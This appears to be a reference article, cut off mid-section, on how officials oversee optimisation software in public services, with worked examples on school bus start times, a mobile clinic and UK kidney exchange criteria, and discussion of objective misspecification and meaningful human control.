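# Human oversight of optimisation systems in public services

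## How an optimiser works

Human oversight of optimisation systems is the work officials do to direct, check and correct software that chooses plans for a public body. This software, called an optimiser, looks for the plan that scores best on a stated objective among all the plans that meet stated constraints. Public bodies use optimisers to route buses, match donated organs to patients, roster crews and place people. Officials set the objective, which defines a good plan, and the constraints, which define what no plan may do. The software then searches through more plans than anyone could inspect and returns one. Whether officials still control the outcome depends partly on how the software gets from their objective and constraints to that plan.

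### Four schools and one bus fleet

A town has four schools that share a fleet of buses. Ash, the secondary school, needs six bus routes each morning, Birch needs five, Cedar four, and Dell, an infant school, three. Each school may start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. A route takes less than an hour, including the drive to the next school, so one bus can run a route for each of the three start times. The town wants to hire as few buses as possible.

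*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks any such problem into decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are the decision-maker's choices, here the four start times. The objective is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, here the number of buses. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, and the town has two: Ash may not start at 7:30, because teenagers need the sleep, and Dell may not start at 9:30, because its pupils would finish too late. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint written into the model, even if it would not work in practice.

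Scoring a schedule is easy. *A Bounded Formulation for The School Bus Scheduling Problem* (Zeng, Chopra and Smilowitz, 2022) uses a result from 1986 that, once the running times are settled, the fewest buses that can cover a set of routes equals the largest number of routes running at the same moment. For routes at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, one counts the routes at each time and takes the largest count.

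Three choices for each of four schools make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 schedules, few enough to work through by hand in an afternoon. The rule about Ash removes 27 of them and the rule about Dell removes another 18, leaving 36 feasible schedules, which need between seven and eighteen buses. Here are five of them, with the number of routes in brackets.

| 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, Dell (7) | Ash (6) | Birch (5) | 7 |
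| Cedar, Dell (7) | Birch (5) | Ash (6) | 7 |
| Birch (5) | Cedar, Dell (7) | Ash (6) | 7 |
| Birch, Dell (8) | Ash (6) | Cedar (4) | 8 |
| none | all four (18) | none | 18 |

The first three rows are the only schedules that need just seven buses. They score equally on the objective, but a parent at Birch would see a large difference, since Birch starts at 9:30 in the first, 8:30 in the second and 7:30 in the third. Plans like these, with almost the same objective value but different effects on people, are near-equal plans. The model has no basis for choosing among them. It also rests on modelling assumptions, meaning anything it takes as given or leaves out. It treats every bus as alike and traffic as the same each morning, and it ignores whether anyone at Birch minds getting up at six. Real models simplify just as much. Laufer and colleagues point out that a public transport model may represent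 a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

A computer needs all this in symbols. Let a(s, t) equal 1 if school s starts at time t, and 0 if it does not. The town's problem is then to make z as small as possible, subject to:

- a(s, 7:30) + a(s, 8:30) + a(s, 9:30) = 1 for every school s
- 6·a(Ash, t) + 5·a(Birch, t) + 4·a(Cedar, t) + 3·a(Dell, t) ≤ z for every time t
- a(Ash, 7:30) = 0 and a(Dell, 9:30) = 0

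The first line gives each school exactly one start time. The second makes z at least as large as the number of vehicles needed in the busiest slot, so minimising z gives the smallest fleet.

The symbols are unnecessary for four schools, but thirty schools have 3^30 possible schedules, about 2 × 10^14. A computer that scored a million schedules every second would take six and a half years to score them all. In 2021, San Francisco reset the hours of 133 schools, using three possible start times. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, puts the number of options at more than a septillion (a 1 with 24 zeros). If anything, that figure is low, because choosing freely among three start times for each of 133 schools gives a number of schedules with 64 digits.

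### Discarding plans in bulk

Optimisers usually use a method called branch and bound, which avoids checking most of the possible plans individually. *Branch and Bound* (Leung, 2012), a tutorial for MIT students, describes it as "a clever way of enumerating all solutions". The solver, the program that carries out the search, splits the plans into groups and calculates the best score that any plan in each group could possibly reach. If that score is no better than the score of a plan already found, the solver discards the whole group.

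In the four-school example, suppose the solver already has the seven-bus schedule in the first row of the table. It splits the 81 schedules by Ash's start time and discards all 27 with Ash at 7:30 together, because they break a constraint. It then splits the 27 with Ash at 8:30 by Birch's start time. If Birch also starts at 8:30, eleven routes run at that hour, and adding Cedar and Dell cannot reduce that number, so the solver discards those nine schedules. With Birch at 7:30, a schedule could still need fewer than seven buses, so the solver turns to Cedar. Starting Cedar with Birch makes nine routes at the same hour, and starting it with Ash makes ten, so the solver discards the three schedules for each choice. With Cedar at 9:30, the solver has to try Dell's times one by one, and the best schedule it finds there needs eight buses.

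After working through the remaining branches, the solver has scored eight schedules in full, rejected four individually because Dell would start at 9:30, and discarded the other 69 in eleven batches. No batch could have held a schedule with fewer than seven buses, so the solver has proved that seven is the minimum. The two grounds for discarding a batch (nothing in it is feasible, or nothing in it can beat the best plan so far) are standard teaching and appear, for instance, in lecture slides from Bilkent University (2021).

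In the example, counting the routes already placed was enough to estimate the best possible result. Solvers usually get a more accurate estimate from an easier version of the problem, in which a yes-or-no choice may take a value in between. Ash could then start two-thirds at 8:30 and one-third at 9:30, which is impossible in a real timetable but makes the calculation easier. The easier version still allows every real schedule, so its best score is at least as good as the best real one. *The Branch and Bound Method*, a textbook chapter, builds the technique on this fact. For the four schools, the easier version spreads the eighteen routes evenly, six to a slot, which shows before any splitting that every schedule needs at least six buses. Solvers use the same reasoning to calculate the optimality gap, the proven maximum distance between the plan found and the best plan possible, and to produce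 many of the certificates that let someone check an answer without repeating the search.

Branch and bound can still take too long. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, according to course slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin planned school buses in Boston (*From School Buses to Start Times*, 2019). One step of their routing method involves about two million whole-number variables for a district of 200 schools, yet a commercial solver can find the proven best answer in under two hours. Choosing school start times was harder, and other researchers had found that even small cases could be intractable.

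So the researchers chose the start times with a heuristic, a method that looks for a good plan without proving how good it is. It begins with any set of start times, picks a few schools at random, and finds the best times for those schools while keeping the others fixed. It then repeats this with another few schools until nothing improves. On invented districts, changing one school at a time came close to the best result if the researchers ran the method several times from different random starts.

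The fourth row of the table shows why the proviso matters. Birch and Dell start at 7:30, Ash at 8:30 and Cedar at 9:30, and the town needs eight buses. Moving any single school either breaks a constraint or increases the number of buses. Swapping Birch and Cedar reduces the number to seven, but that means moving two schools at once. A heuristic that moves one school at a time would therefore stop at eight, and its output would not show that seven is possible. According to Zeng and colleagues, exact methods generally do well on small cases but struggle on large ones, while heuristics can handle large cases but typically come without guarantees.

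People who build these models seem fairly relaxed about trading optimality for speed. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 of them for *It Was a Magical Box*, and several described settling for a plan that was good enough and ready on time. One had started with a model that ran for more than 24 hours, and ended up breaking it into stages and adding heuristics. The same person had experimented with the settings of Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, and concluded that "it's still like a black box". The sample was small and included six doctoral students, but the interviewees were trained in the subject. Each step of a search is simple arithmetic, but a real run has far too many steps for anyone to read.

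### Ranking, matching and searching

Many systems that public bodies call algorithms do not search in this way. A ranking rule, for example, uses a formula to score each case separately, and the cases with the highest scores are served first. A housing office might give 15 points for a medical need, 10 for overcrowding and one for each year on the waiting list. An applicant with a medical need and seven years on the list would have 22 points. She can calculate this herself, and an official can tell her exactly which fact would have changed the result.

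In one common matching procedure for allocating school places, every child applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. The rejected children apply to their next choice, and a school may now drop a child it was holding in favour of a new applicant with higher priority. The process ends when every child either has a place or has no choices left. In a large city the full record of these steps would be long, but a person could write it out, and the part that concerns one family is short. For example, a child may have missed a place at her first school because children with older siblings there took the last ones, and then got a place at her second.

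The bus timetable offers no such path. Ask why Birch starts at 9:30 and the honest answer is that Cedar and Dell fit together in one slot, Ash fills another, and every alternative is forbidden, dearer or no cheaper. Now suppose that Dell grows from three routes to six. The cheapest arrangement puts Birch and Cedar together, so families at Birch may find their mornings rearranged although nothing at Birch has changed. A patient official could trace this with four schools. With 133, nobody could. (The kinds also mix in practice. A ranking rule can supply the scores that a search then adds up.)

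Public evidence about oversight comes from all three kinds of system, but findings about one kind do not apply equally to the others. If officials misunderstood a points formula that they could have worked through by hand, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a search. Evidence that they understood the formula is a weaker guide to how well they would understand a search, because they could not check a search by hand.

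### Who does what

Elected or senior officials usually set the aims. Analysts, on staff or at a vendor, turn the aims into a model, and the solver produces a plan from it. Drivers, schedulers and caseworkers then carry out the plan. Laufer and colleagues observe that a model may pass between analysts, engineers and executives even though it represents them all as a single decision-maker.

Most of the judgement goes into turning aims into a model. The developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed said that clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague and sometimes contradictory. The developers wrote down what they understood, built a model, showed the client a plan and waited for objections. One transport analyst with more than ten years' experience reckoned that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" as far as the client was concerned. The figure is not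 meant literally. The client would say that the plan broke some rule, and the analyst would reply that nobody had mentioned it. This process catches a missing constraint only if somebody looks at the plan and sees that it is wrong.

Boston's school district ran a national competition for a better way to build bus routes, and the MIT team that won wrote the algorithm the district went on to use, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a journal article about the project. Bertsimas and colleagues write that, for start times, the district decides which objectives count and how much weight each one has, and the researchers supply the mathematics. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an account from the professional society for operations research, reports that a company Bertsimas later started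 was in talks with almost 30 districts about similar software. Officials in those districts would presumably start from a model whose main features other people had already chosen.

San Francisco divided the work differently, by letting officials run the optimiser themselves. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, a talk about the project by one of its three researchers, Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but cannot solve the problem, while researchers have the algorithms but lack the policy context. UVA Darden recounts that the team used a rougher estimate of transport costs, which cut the time for one schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds, and gave the district a spreadsheet on which staff could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best schedules that remained. In INFORMS's *New Analytics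 Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times*, Arthur Delarue, who worked on both cities' schedules, claimed that his own team's approach "gave policymakers real control over the process". The spreadsheet did give officials control over the constraints used in the search, but it takes a further argument to show that they also controlled the resulting schedules.

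## The argument that setting the goal keeps people in control

The further argument is that the plan is the officials' own, even if none of them could have found it, because they choose the objective and the constraints. The solver has no aims of its own and only finds the plan that best serves theirs. If this is right, officials do not need to follow the search, and they can oversee an optimiser simply by writing the objective well.

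### The argument in law

The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017) have worked the argument out most fully. In *Regulating by Robot*, they asked whether US federal agencies could lawfully let software make their decisions. They wrote mainly about machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. But machine learning also works towards an objective that people set, and one use they describe comes close to an optimiser. People write several versions of a regulation in advance, and the software simulates how businesses would respond to each and picks the one that scores best on the agency's objective.

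The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate some of that power to an agency only if it supplies "an intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese and Lehr point out that the software cannot run without an objective, and that courts have accepted instructions as loose as acting in the "public interest". A precise, measurable goal should therefore meet the standard easily.

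Whether a machine may receive such power at all is a harder question, because the Supreme Court has objected strongly to Congress giving it to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr give three reasons for treating software differently. Private parties have interests of their own, whereas software optimises for what officials specify. Officials also make the final decision, because they can reject a rule, change the specification or "pull the plug". Finally, Coglianese and Lehr regard the software as a measuring tool, like the thermometer a food inspector uses to find the best temperature for storing fish. They cite a 2004 case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's audience figures to apply its limits on radio ownership, because the Commission still made the decision.

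Coglianese and Lehr's real-world example is the traffic signals of Los Angeles. Street sensors feed data to a system that works out when each light should change to keep traffic flowing. Each signal counts as a very simple rule in their account, because it determines who may drive along a street at a given moment. No official decides when a particular light changes, and none can really explain why it changed when it did. But officials chose the goal and can turn the system off, so on this reasoning the city remains in charge.

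This is a persuasive reading of the doctrine, but it proves less about control. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that courts have never demanded much intelligibility, and that the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only a couple of times, all during the New Deal. A test that nearly every law passes is a weak guide to whether officials control a bus timetable. Coglianese and Lehr also accept that officials may be unable to monitor a very fast system as it runs, and may only be able to disable it afterwards.

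The thermometer is also a poor comparison because an inspector can check its reading against a second thermometer and then decide what to do with the fish, while an optimiser's output is already a proposed decision. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a short summary of their article in The Regulatory Review, the same two scholars suggest that an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by showing that a rule optimises "a well-constructed, policy-relevant objective function". The adequacy of that justification would depend almost entirely on whether the objective is well constructed.

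### Best in the model and best in the town

An exact solver finds a plan that scores best on the quantities the model counts, among the plans the model allows, as it did for the town with four schools. But officials want control over what happens in the town, so the argument works only if that plan is also the best one for the purposes they had in mind.

Even within the model, the objective may not determine the outcome. The town has three possible seven-bus schedules, and a solver that replaces a schedule only when it finds a better one will keep whichever of the three it finds first. So although officials chose the size of the fleet, nobody chose whether families at Birch get up at six, which can depend on the order of the search.

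A more serious difficulty comes from what the model leaves out. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that omissions can make the best real plan look inferior in the model. A plan is inferior if another plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose a town is choosing where to put its bus stops, and its model includes only the number of buses and the average ride time. Plan A needs 20 buses and gives pupils an average ride of 30 minutes. Plan B needs 21 buses and the average ride is 32 minutes, so it is inferior in the model. But the model does not include the fact that 60 children would have to cross a main road under plan A and none would under plan B.

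Many officials would gladly accept one more bus and two more minutes to keep 60 children off that road, but they cannot get plan B by adjusting the weights. If each bus adds p penalty points and each minute adds q, plan A scores 20p + 30q and plan B scores 21p + 32q. Plan B is worse by p + 2q whatever positive values the officials choose, so the setting that is supposed to give them control has no effect on the choice they care about. They could add road crossings to the objective, but somebody would have to think of it first. Brill advised people to stop expecting a model to deliver "the answer" and to use it to generate alternatives and stimulate ideas. He later developed this approach into a method.

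The claim that officials choose the objective also needs qualifying. Liebman's *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* (1976) describes public problems as frequently ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and several vague objectives, and gives this as the reason formal optimisation was not widely accepted. It has become more accepted since then, as the Boston and San Francisco cases show, but the developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed found that objectives are still vague. If officials supply a general direction and an analyst supplies the numbers, the analyst partly chooses the objective.

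Laufer and colleagues set out six problems that people using optimisation may neglect.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The model omits a value or puts it in the wrong place | A city lets private firms run transport for profit, with a minimum level of access for poorer areas, and the firms provide only the minimum |
| The model separates decisions that affect each other | A transit authority fixes its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterwards, although both change the traffic |
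| The objective represents only some people's interests | A company board with no workers on it pays out its earnings as dividends |
| The data measure the wrong thing | A health system predicts patients' future costs when it should predict their needs |
| The analyst simplifies the problem carelessly | A firm calls an approximate answer optimal without saying how far off it could be |
| People treat "optimal" as a justification | Managers make a decision and then build a model that recommends it |

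The transport example shows that much can depend on whether a value is the goal or a constraint. A public agency could maximise access within a fixed budget. This involves the same two values as the private arrangement, access and money, but poorer areas might get a very different service. Exceeding the minimum set by a constraint does not improve a plan's score, so the best-scoring plan often only just meets it.

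Laufer and colleagues take the health example from a study of a real system that assessed about 200 million Americans a year. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, their past costs understated their needs, so the system recommended extra help for fewer of them. Presumably nobody wanted that result, but the objective was precise and the software optimised for it correctly.

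The last row of the table poses an odd problem for the argument. Laufer and colleagues observe that any decision can be the optimal solution to some problem if someone narrows the options enough and words the objective to suit. Officials who work backwards from a decision in this way control the outcome, but their model gives nobody else a reason to accept it. An outsider also cannot tell from the model alone whether they left something out by accident or on purpose.

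### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect that things left out of an objective will get worse rather than stay as they were. In the model, people value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each one it includes. The optimiser then improves its score step by step, as far as the resources allow.

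Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to spend on an attribute in the objective. That would raise the score, so the process could not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four amounts, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, from a starting point chosen here for easy arithmetic.

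| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, so anyone who watched only the objective would see steady progress. Overall value rises at first, because the system had been neglecting revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, the same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers put in the objective.

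The second theorem concerns how far overall value can fall, and it has two conditions. First, for any level of overall value, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of overall value, however low, optimising the incomplete objective is certain to bring overall value down to that level or lower if the first condition holds and the missing attribute's lower limit is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described and every method of optimising it. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because someone could construct an incomplete objective and a path that avoid the loss. In the example, overall value stops at 14.1 because no attribute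 falls below zero.

Few public services match these conditions exactly. An optimiser that plans next year's bus routes runs for a while and stops. Limits on drivers' hours or pupils' journeys restrict how bad some of the things the objective omits can get. Buses also come in whole numbers, so adding two minutes to a child's journey may not save a bus, in which case it would not improve the plan's score. The theorems describe a model and are not evidence about any particular city. But the mechanism behind the first theorem is simple enough to apply to real services. Whenever making an omitted thing worse would free up something the objective counts, the best-scoring plan makes it worse until it reaches an explicit limit.

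One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. This prevents the loss, but it is hard to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. Another is to let people revise the objective or switch the optimiser off at regular intervals. In their model, this guarantees some improvement if the objective contains the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, the optimiser wastes nothing, and the world changes slowly compared with the pace of revisions. If the optimiser might be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately, which also rules out any gain.

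Coglianese and Lehr point out that officials can always shut a system down. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person with that power sees the whole state of the world, including everything the objective leaves out. A transport official who gets a monthly report on fleet size and fuel does not see all of this, so although she has the same power to stop the system, she is less likely to know that she should.

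### Two conditions for meaningful control

If choosing the goal is not enough to keep people in control, other conditions are needed. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started with autonomous weapons but intended the account to cover other systems too, such as self-driving cars.

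Both conditions require more than having a person "in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone can be present and able to intervene but lack the information or options to affect what matters most. Someone can also contribute deliberately to an outcome without being able to appreciate what the system can do.

Plan A, under which 60 children would cross the main road, fails the tracking condition. Officials have a good reason to keep children off that road, but the model would recommend the same plan if 600 had to cross. The Los Angeles signals may do better because they respond to traffic as it changes. If the city wants traffic to flow, the lights are responding to that reason, even though nobody can explain a particular red light. If the city also cares how long pedestrians wait, the signals meet the condition only if they take account of those waits too.

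The tracing condition is easier to meet formally, since somebody usually approves a plan. But that person may have had no way of knowing about the main road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that holding someone responsible who lacked the relevant kind of control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

### Aircraft, medicines and human planners

It would be unreasonable to insist that officials follow a solver's search, because people can control things without following how they work. Pilots do not solve the equations of airflow during a flight, and doctors have prescribed some medicines for decades before anyone understood how they worked.

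They give much less support to the idea that setting the goal is sufficient. People who board an aircraft rely on more than its designers' aim of a safe flight. Pilots know how the aircraft responds to the controls and when it will stall. A medicine has been tested on patients, and it comes with a list of side effects and advice about when to stop taking it. In both cases people have evidence of what happens in practice, usually from many uses of the same product. A new timetable for one town has no such record on its first morning, and residents may not agree on what would count as success.

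Another objection is that ministers never followed their human planners' reasoning either. Coglianese and Lehr make a legal version of this point. They argue that the head of an agency may rely on aides and subordinates because she can override them, and that the same should apply to software. The comparison is fair, since the realistic alternative to an optimiser is a planning office, not a minister who understands everything. In some respects the optimiser is better, because human planners may have interests of their own and never state their priorities, whereas anyone with access can read the optimiser's written objective. Long before they had computers, ministers faced what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the difficulty of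 specifying objectives for AI to this problem.

But a good human planner considers things nobody asks her to. She knows that small children should not have to cross a main road, and would probably say so if a plan required it. She is also likely to start from last year's timetable and change a few things, which leaves most of what nobody mentioned roughly as it was. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. An optimiser that rebuilds the whole timetable gives no such protection unless someone writes it into the model. Ministers could manage without understanding every assumption partly because their planners understood some of them. When an optimiser replaces the planner, someone else has to provide that understanding, and an analyst can do so only if she knows which omissions the minister would object to.

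### Five tests of understanding

Officials therefore need to understand what the model assumes and how it behaves, but they do not need to read the steps of the search. The five tests below set out what an official with this understanding should be able to do. They are this reference's working standard, based on the arguments above, and have no official status.

1. State what is traded for what. An official should know how much of one good thing the model will give up to get more of another, such as how many extra minutes on the average ride it would accept to save one bus. Saying that the plan is "efficient" does not answer the question.

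2. Name the main omissions. Nobody can list everything a model leaves out. An official should still be able to name the things that matter most to the people affected, and say which of them are likely to get worse as the score gets better.

3. Predict how the plan shifts when an input changes. Suppose the town with four schools dropped its rule against Ash starting at 7:30. An official who understood the model would expect the fleet to stay at seven buses. Four schools still have to fit into three slots, and even the two smallest, Cedar and Dell, need seven buses between them.

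4. Recognise false inputs. The town's model assumes that a route takes less than an hour. If it really takes 70 minutes, a bus that does a 7:30 route cannot do an 8:30 one, and the first seven-bus schedule in the table of start times needs thirteen buses. An official should know which assumptions matter this much, and be able to tell when one of them is wrong.

5. Know when to stop. Before the plan starts, officials should settle what results would make them withdraw it, who has the authority to do so, and what would run in its place.

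Officials may ask analysts for help with any of these, but the people who can accept or reject the plan must understand the answers well enough to act on them. The third test is the easiest to check, because an official can write down a prediction and then run the software. The test should also be realistic, since nobody could predict every start time for 133 schools. But an official might reasonably be expected to say whether the cost will rise or fall, roughly by how much, and which groups of families are likely to notice.

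## Writing the objective

Most public decisions have more than one aim, and someone must decide how to combine them before an optimiser can compare plans. Officials can give each aim a weight and add up the results, put the aims in strict order of priority, or set a minimum for one aim and maximise another. The choice of method can change which plan ranks first, so it is more than a detail for an analyst to settle.

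### Three ways to combine two aims

Suppose a health board runs a mobile clinic five days a week. Each day it can send the clinic either to Northside, a dense district, or to Hillside, a remote one where few people see a doctor. The board wants to see as many patients as possible and also to reach people in Hillside. Each extra day in the same district brings in fewer new patients than the one before. The board has six possible plans, ranging from no days in Hillside to all five.

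| Days in Hillside | Northside patients | Hillside patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 130 | 18 | 148 |
| 2 | 105 | 32 | 137 |
| 3 | 75 | 42 | 117 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Under a strict priority order, with total patients first and Hillside second, the clinic never goes to Hillside. One day there would reach 18 people and lower the total by only two, but a strict order rules out any reduction in the total. Hillside could affect the result only if two plans tied on the total. If the order is reversed, the clinic spends all week at Hillside and sees a third of the patients it could have seen.

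Suppose the board uses a weighted sum that counts each Hillside patient as 1.5 patients. One day in Hillside scores 157 (130 + 27), compared with 150 for no days and 153 for two, so the clinic goes there once a week. If the board instead requires at least 30 Hillside patients and maximises the total, the best plan has two days in Hillside. Hillside got zero, one or two days depending on how the objective was written, although the facts and the board's two aims stayed the same.

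The weighted sum lets a large gain on one aim make up for a small loss on another, which is how people usually make such choices. Its drawback is that somebody has to defend the weight. In this example, one day in Hillside wins at any weight between about 1.11 and 1.79, so board members who disagree about the weight may still agree on the plan.

A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible plan, whatever the weight. Suppose four days in Northside brought in only 123 patients, so that the total for the plan with one Hillside day was 141. That plan would need a weight above 1.5 to score higher than staying in Northside, and a weight below about 1.29 to score higher than spending two days in Hillside. No weight meets both conditions, although many people might prefer that plan. A threshold of 15 Hillside patients would select it.

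A priority order needs no numbers, and it suits cases where nobody would accept any loss on the first aim. A threshold is easy to state and to check afterwards, but a small increase in the minimum can cause a large loss overall. Raising it from 32 Hillside patients to 33 requires a third day there and reduces the total by 20 patients. Before officials set a threshold, they should ask what they would give up to meet it and what they would give up at the next step up.

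### Kidney exchange and its five ranked criteria

The UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme is a good public example of a priority order. Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is not a suitable match. Two such pairs can swap donors, and three pairs can exchange in a ring. An altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger, can also start a chain of donations. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, looks for the best combination four times a year. The February 2020 run included 299 pairs and 29 altruistic donors and identified 95 possible transplants (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2020).

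The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), lists five criteria in order.

1. Maximise the number of effective two-way exchanges. This includes three-way exchanges in which two of the pairs could still swap if the third dropped out.
2. Without reducing that number, maximise the total number of transplants.
3. Subject to both of these, use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
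4. Then maximise the number of built-in two-way swaps within the remaining three-way exchanges.
5. Finally, maximise the total match score.

The match score gives a patient 50 points for each earlier run they took part in, and up to 50 more if their immune system would react to most donors. A close tissue match adds up to 15 points, and an age gap of less than 20 years between donors adds three.

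*New Algorithms for Hierarchical Optimization in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Delorme, García and colleagues, 2023) describes how the solver takes the criteria one at a time. It finds the best possible value on the first criterion, adds a constraint that holds the plan to that value, then optimises the second criterion, and so on down the list. Each criterion therefore only separates plans that tie on all the criteria above it. In the paper's experiments, a pool of 50 recipients and three altruistic donors could have more than 1,000 plans with the maximum number of transplants. With 100 recipients and five altruistic donors, the figure passed 100,000.

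Clinicians can write such a list because it concerns things they know about. A planned exchange often collapses because somebody falls ill or a late test shows that a kidney will not suit. *Summer School on Matching Problems, Markets and Mechanisms*, lecture slides by Manlove, the computer scientist who leads the University of Glasgow's work on the scheme, gives figures for the 19 runs from July 2008 to January 2013. The software picked 60 two-way and 68 three-way exchanges, and 47 two-way and 31 three-way exchanges went ahead. Some of the 47 were probably what remained of a three-way exchange. In April 2012, for instance, one two-way exchange took place although the plan contained none.

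The computing problem is much harder than it looks from the list. Once the scheme allows three-way exchanges, even finding the largest number of transplants is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast on every large case. As with school start times, the difficulty is the number of combinations. NHS Blood and Transplant puts the possible donor–recipient matches in one run at 2,000 to 5,000. A clinician shown two finished plans can count the exchanges in each and say which ranks higher under the criteria, even though she could not have found either plan herself. The search has caused little trouble in practice. Manlove reported that the software had solved every real case up to then in under a second, and that his team accepted only answers proven to be the best.

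Writing a good list also means knowing what it rules out. Under this one, no number of match points can outweigh an extra transplant. Manlove gives an example in which one plan has three transplants and a total score of 250, while another has five transplants and a score of 25. The second plan wins if the two tie on two-way exchanges. Most people would probably agree with that, but it means that a wait of ten runs counts in someone's favour only when plans tie on the first four criteria.

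The top criterion is more contentious. Delorme and colleagues point out that putting two-way exchanges first can reduce the number of transplants. Suppose there are six pairs, and A and B could swap. A could also form a three-way exchange with C and D, and B with E and F, but neither contains a built-in swap. Under the UK order, the scheme chooses the swap between A and B, so it plans two transplants when six were possible. If exchanges went ahead as often as they did in the early runs, the two three-way exchanges would yield about 2.7 transplants on average and the swap about 1.6. This is an extreme case, and a real pool would usually offer C, D, E and F other options. Still, the list sets no limit on how many transplants the scheme may give up for one more two-way exchange.

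Unlike the UK, Spain and the Netherlands put the total number of transplants first. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the criteria and their order can differ greatly between countries. Delorme and colleagues expected the UK to drop its first criterion if it allowed longer chains, but the policy that took effect in April 2026 keeps it. In its slides, NHS Blood and Transplant gives the aim as "maximise number of transplants according to criteria developed with transplant community". An official could easily remember only the first half of that and misstate the scheme's top priority.

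The best way to find out what is lost by ranking the criteria in a particular order is to change the order and run the software again. Manlove's slides describe a toolkit for doing this, which his team built because NHS Blood and Transplant wanted to know how each rule affected the results. Constraints also matter. *Paired and altruistic kidney donation in the UK*, a study of the real matching runs, concludes that four-way exchanges would probably add a significant number of transplants. The University of Glasgow's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation* credits its software with 316 additional transplants since August 2013, 44% more than earlier algorithms would have identified. That is strong evidence that the search is better, but it does not show whether the criteria are in the right order.

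### Asking the public for weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) write that when a kidney exchange uses weights, a committee often sets them ad hoc. They tried getting the weights from members of the public instead.

They first asked 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. People named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the question had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. For health problems linked to behaviour, such as diet or drug use, the counts were 53 and five, and for other health problems they were 44 and nine. Whether a patient had dependents came fourth, well behind the others.

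Next, 289 other people chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight patients.

Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p(i) and assumes that people choose i over j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). They fixed the highest score at 1.

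| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 0.003 |

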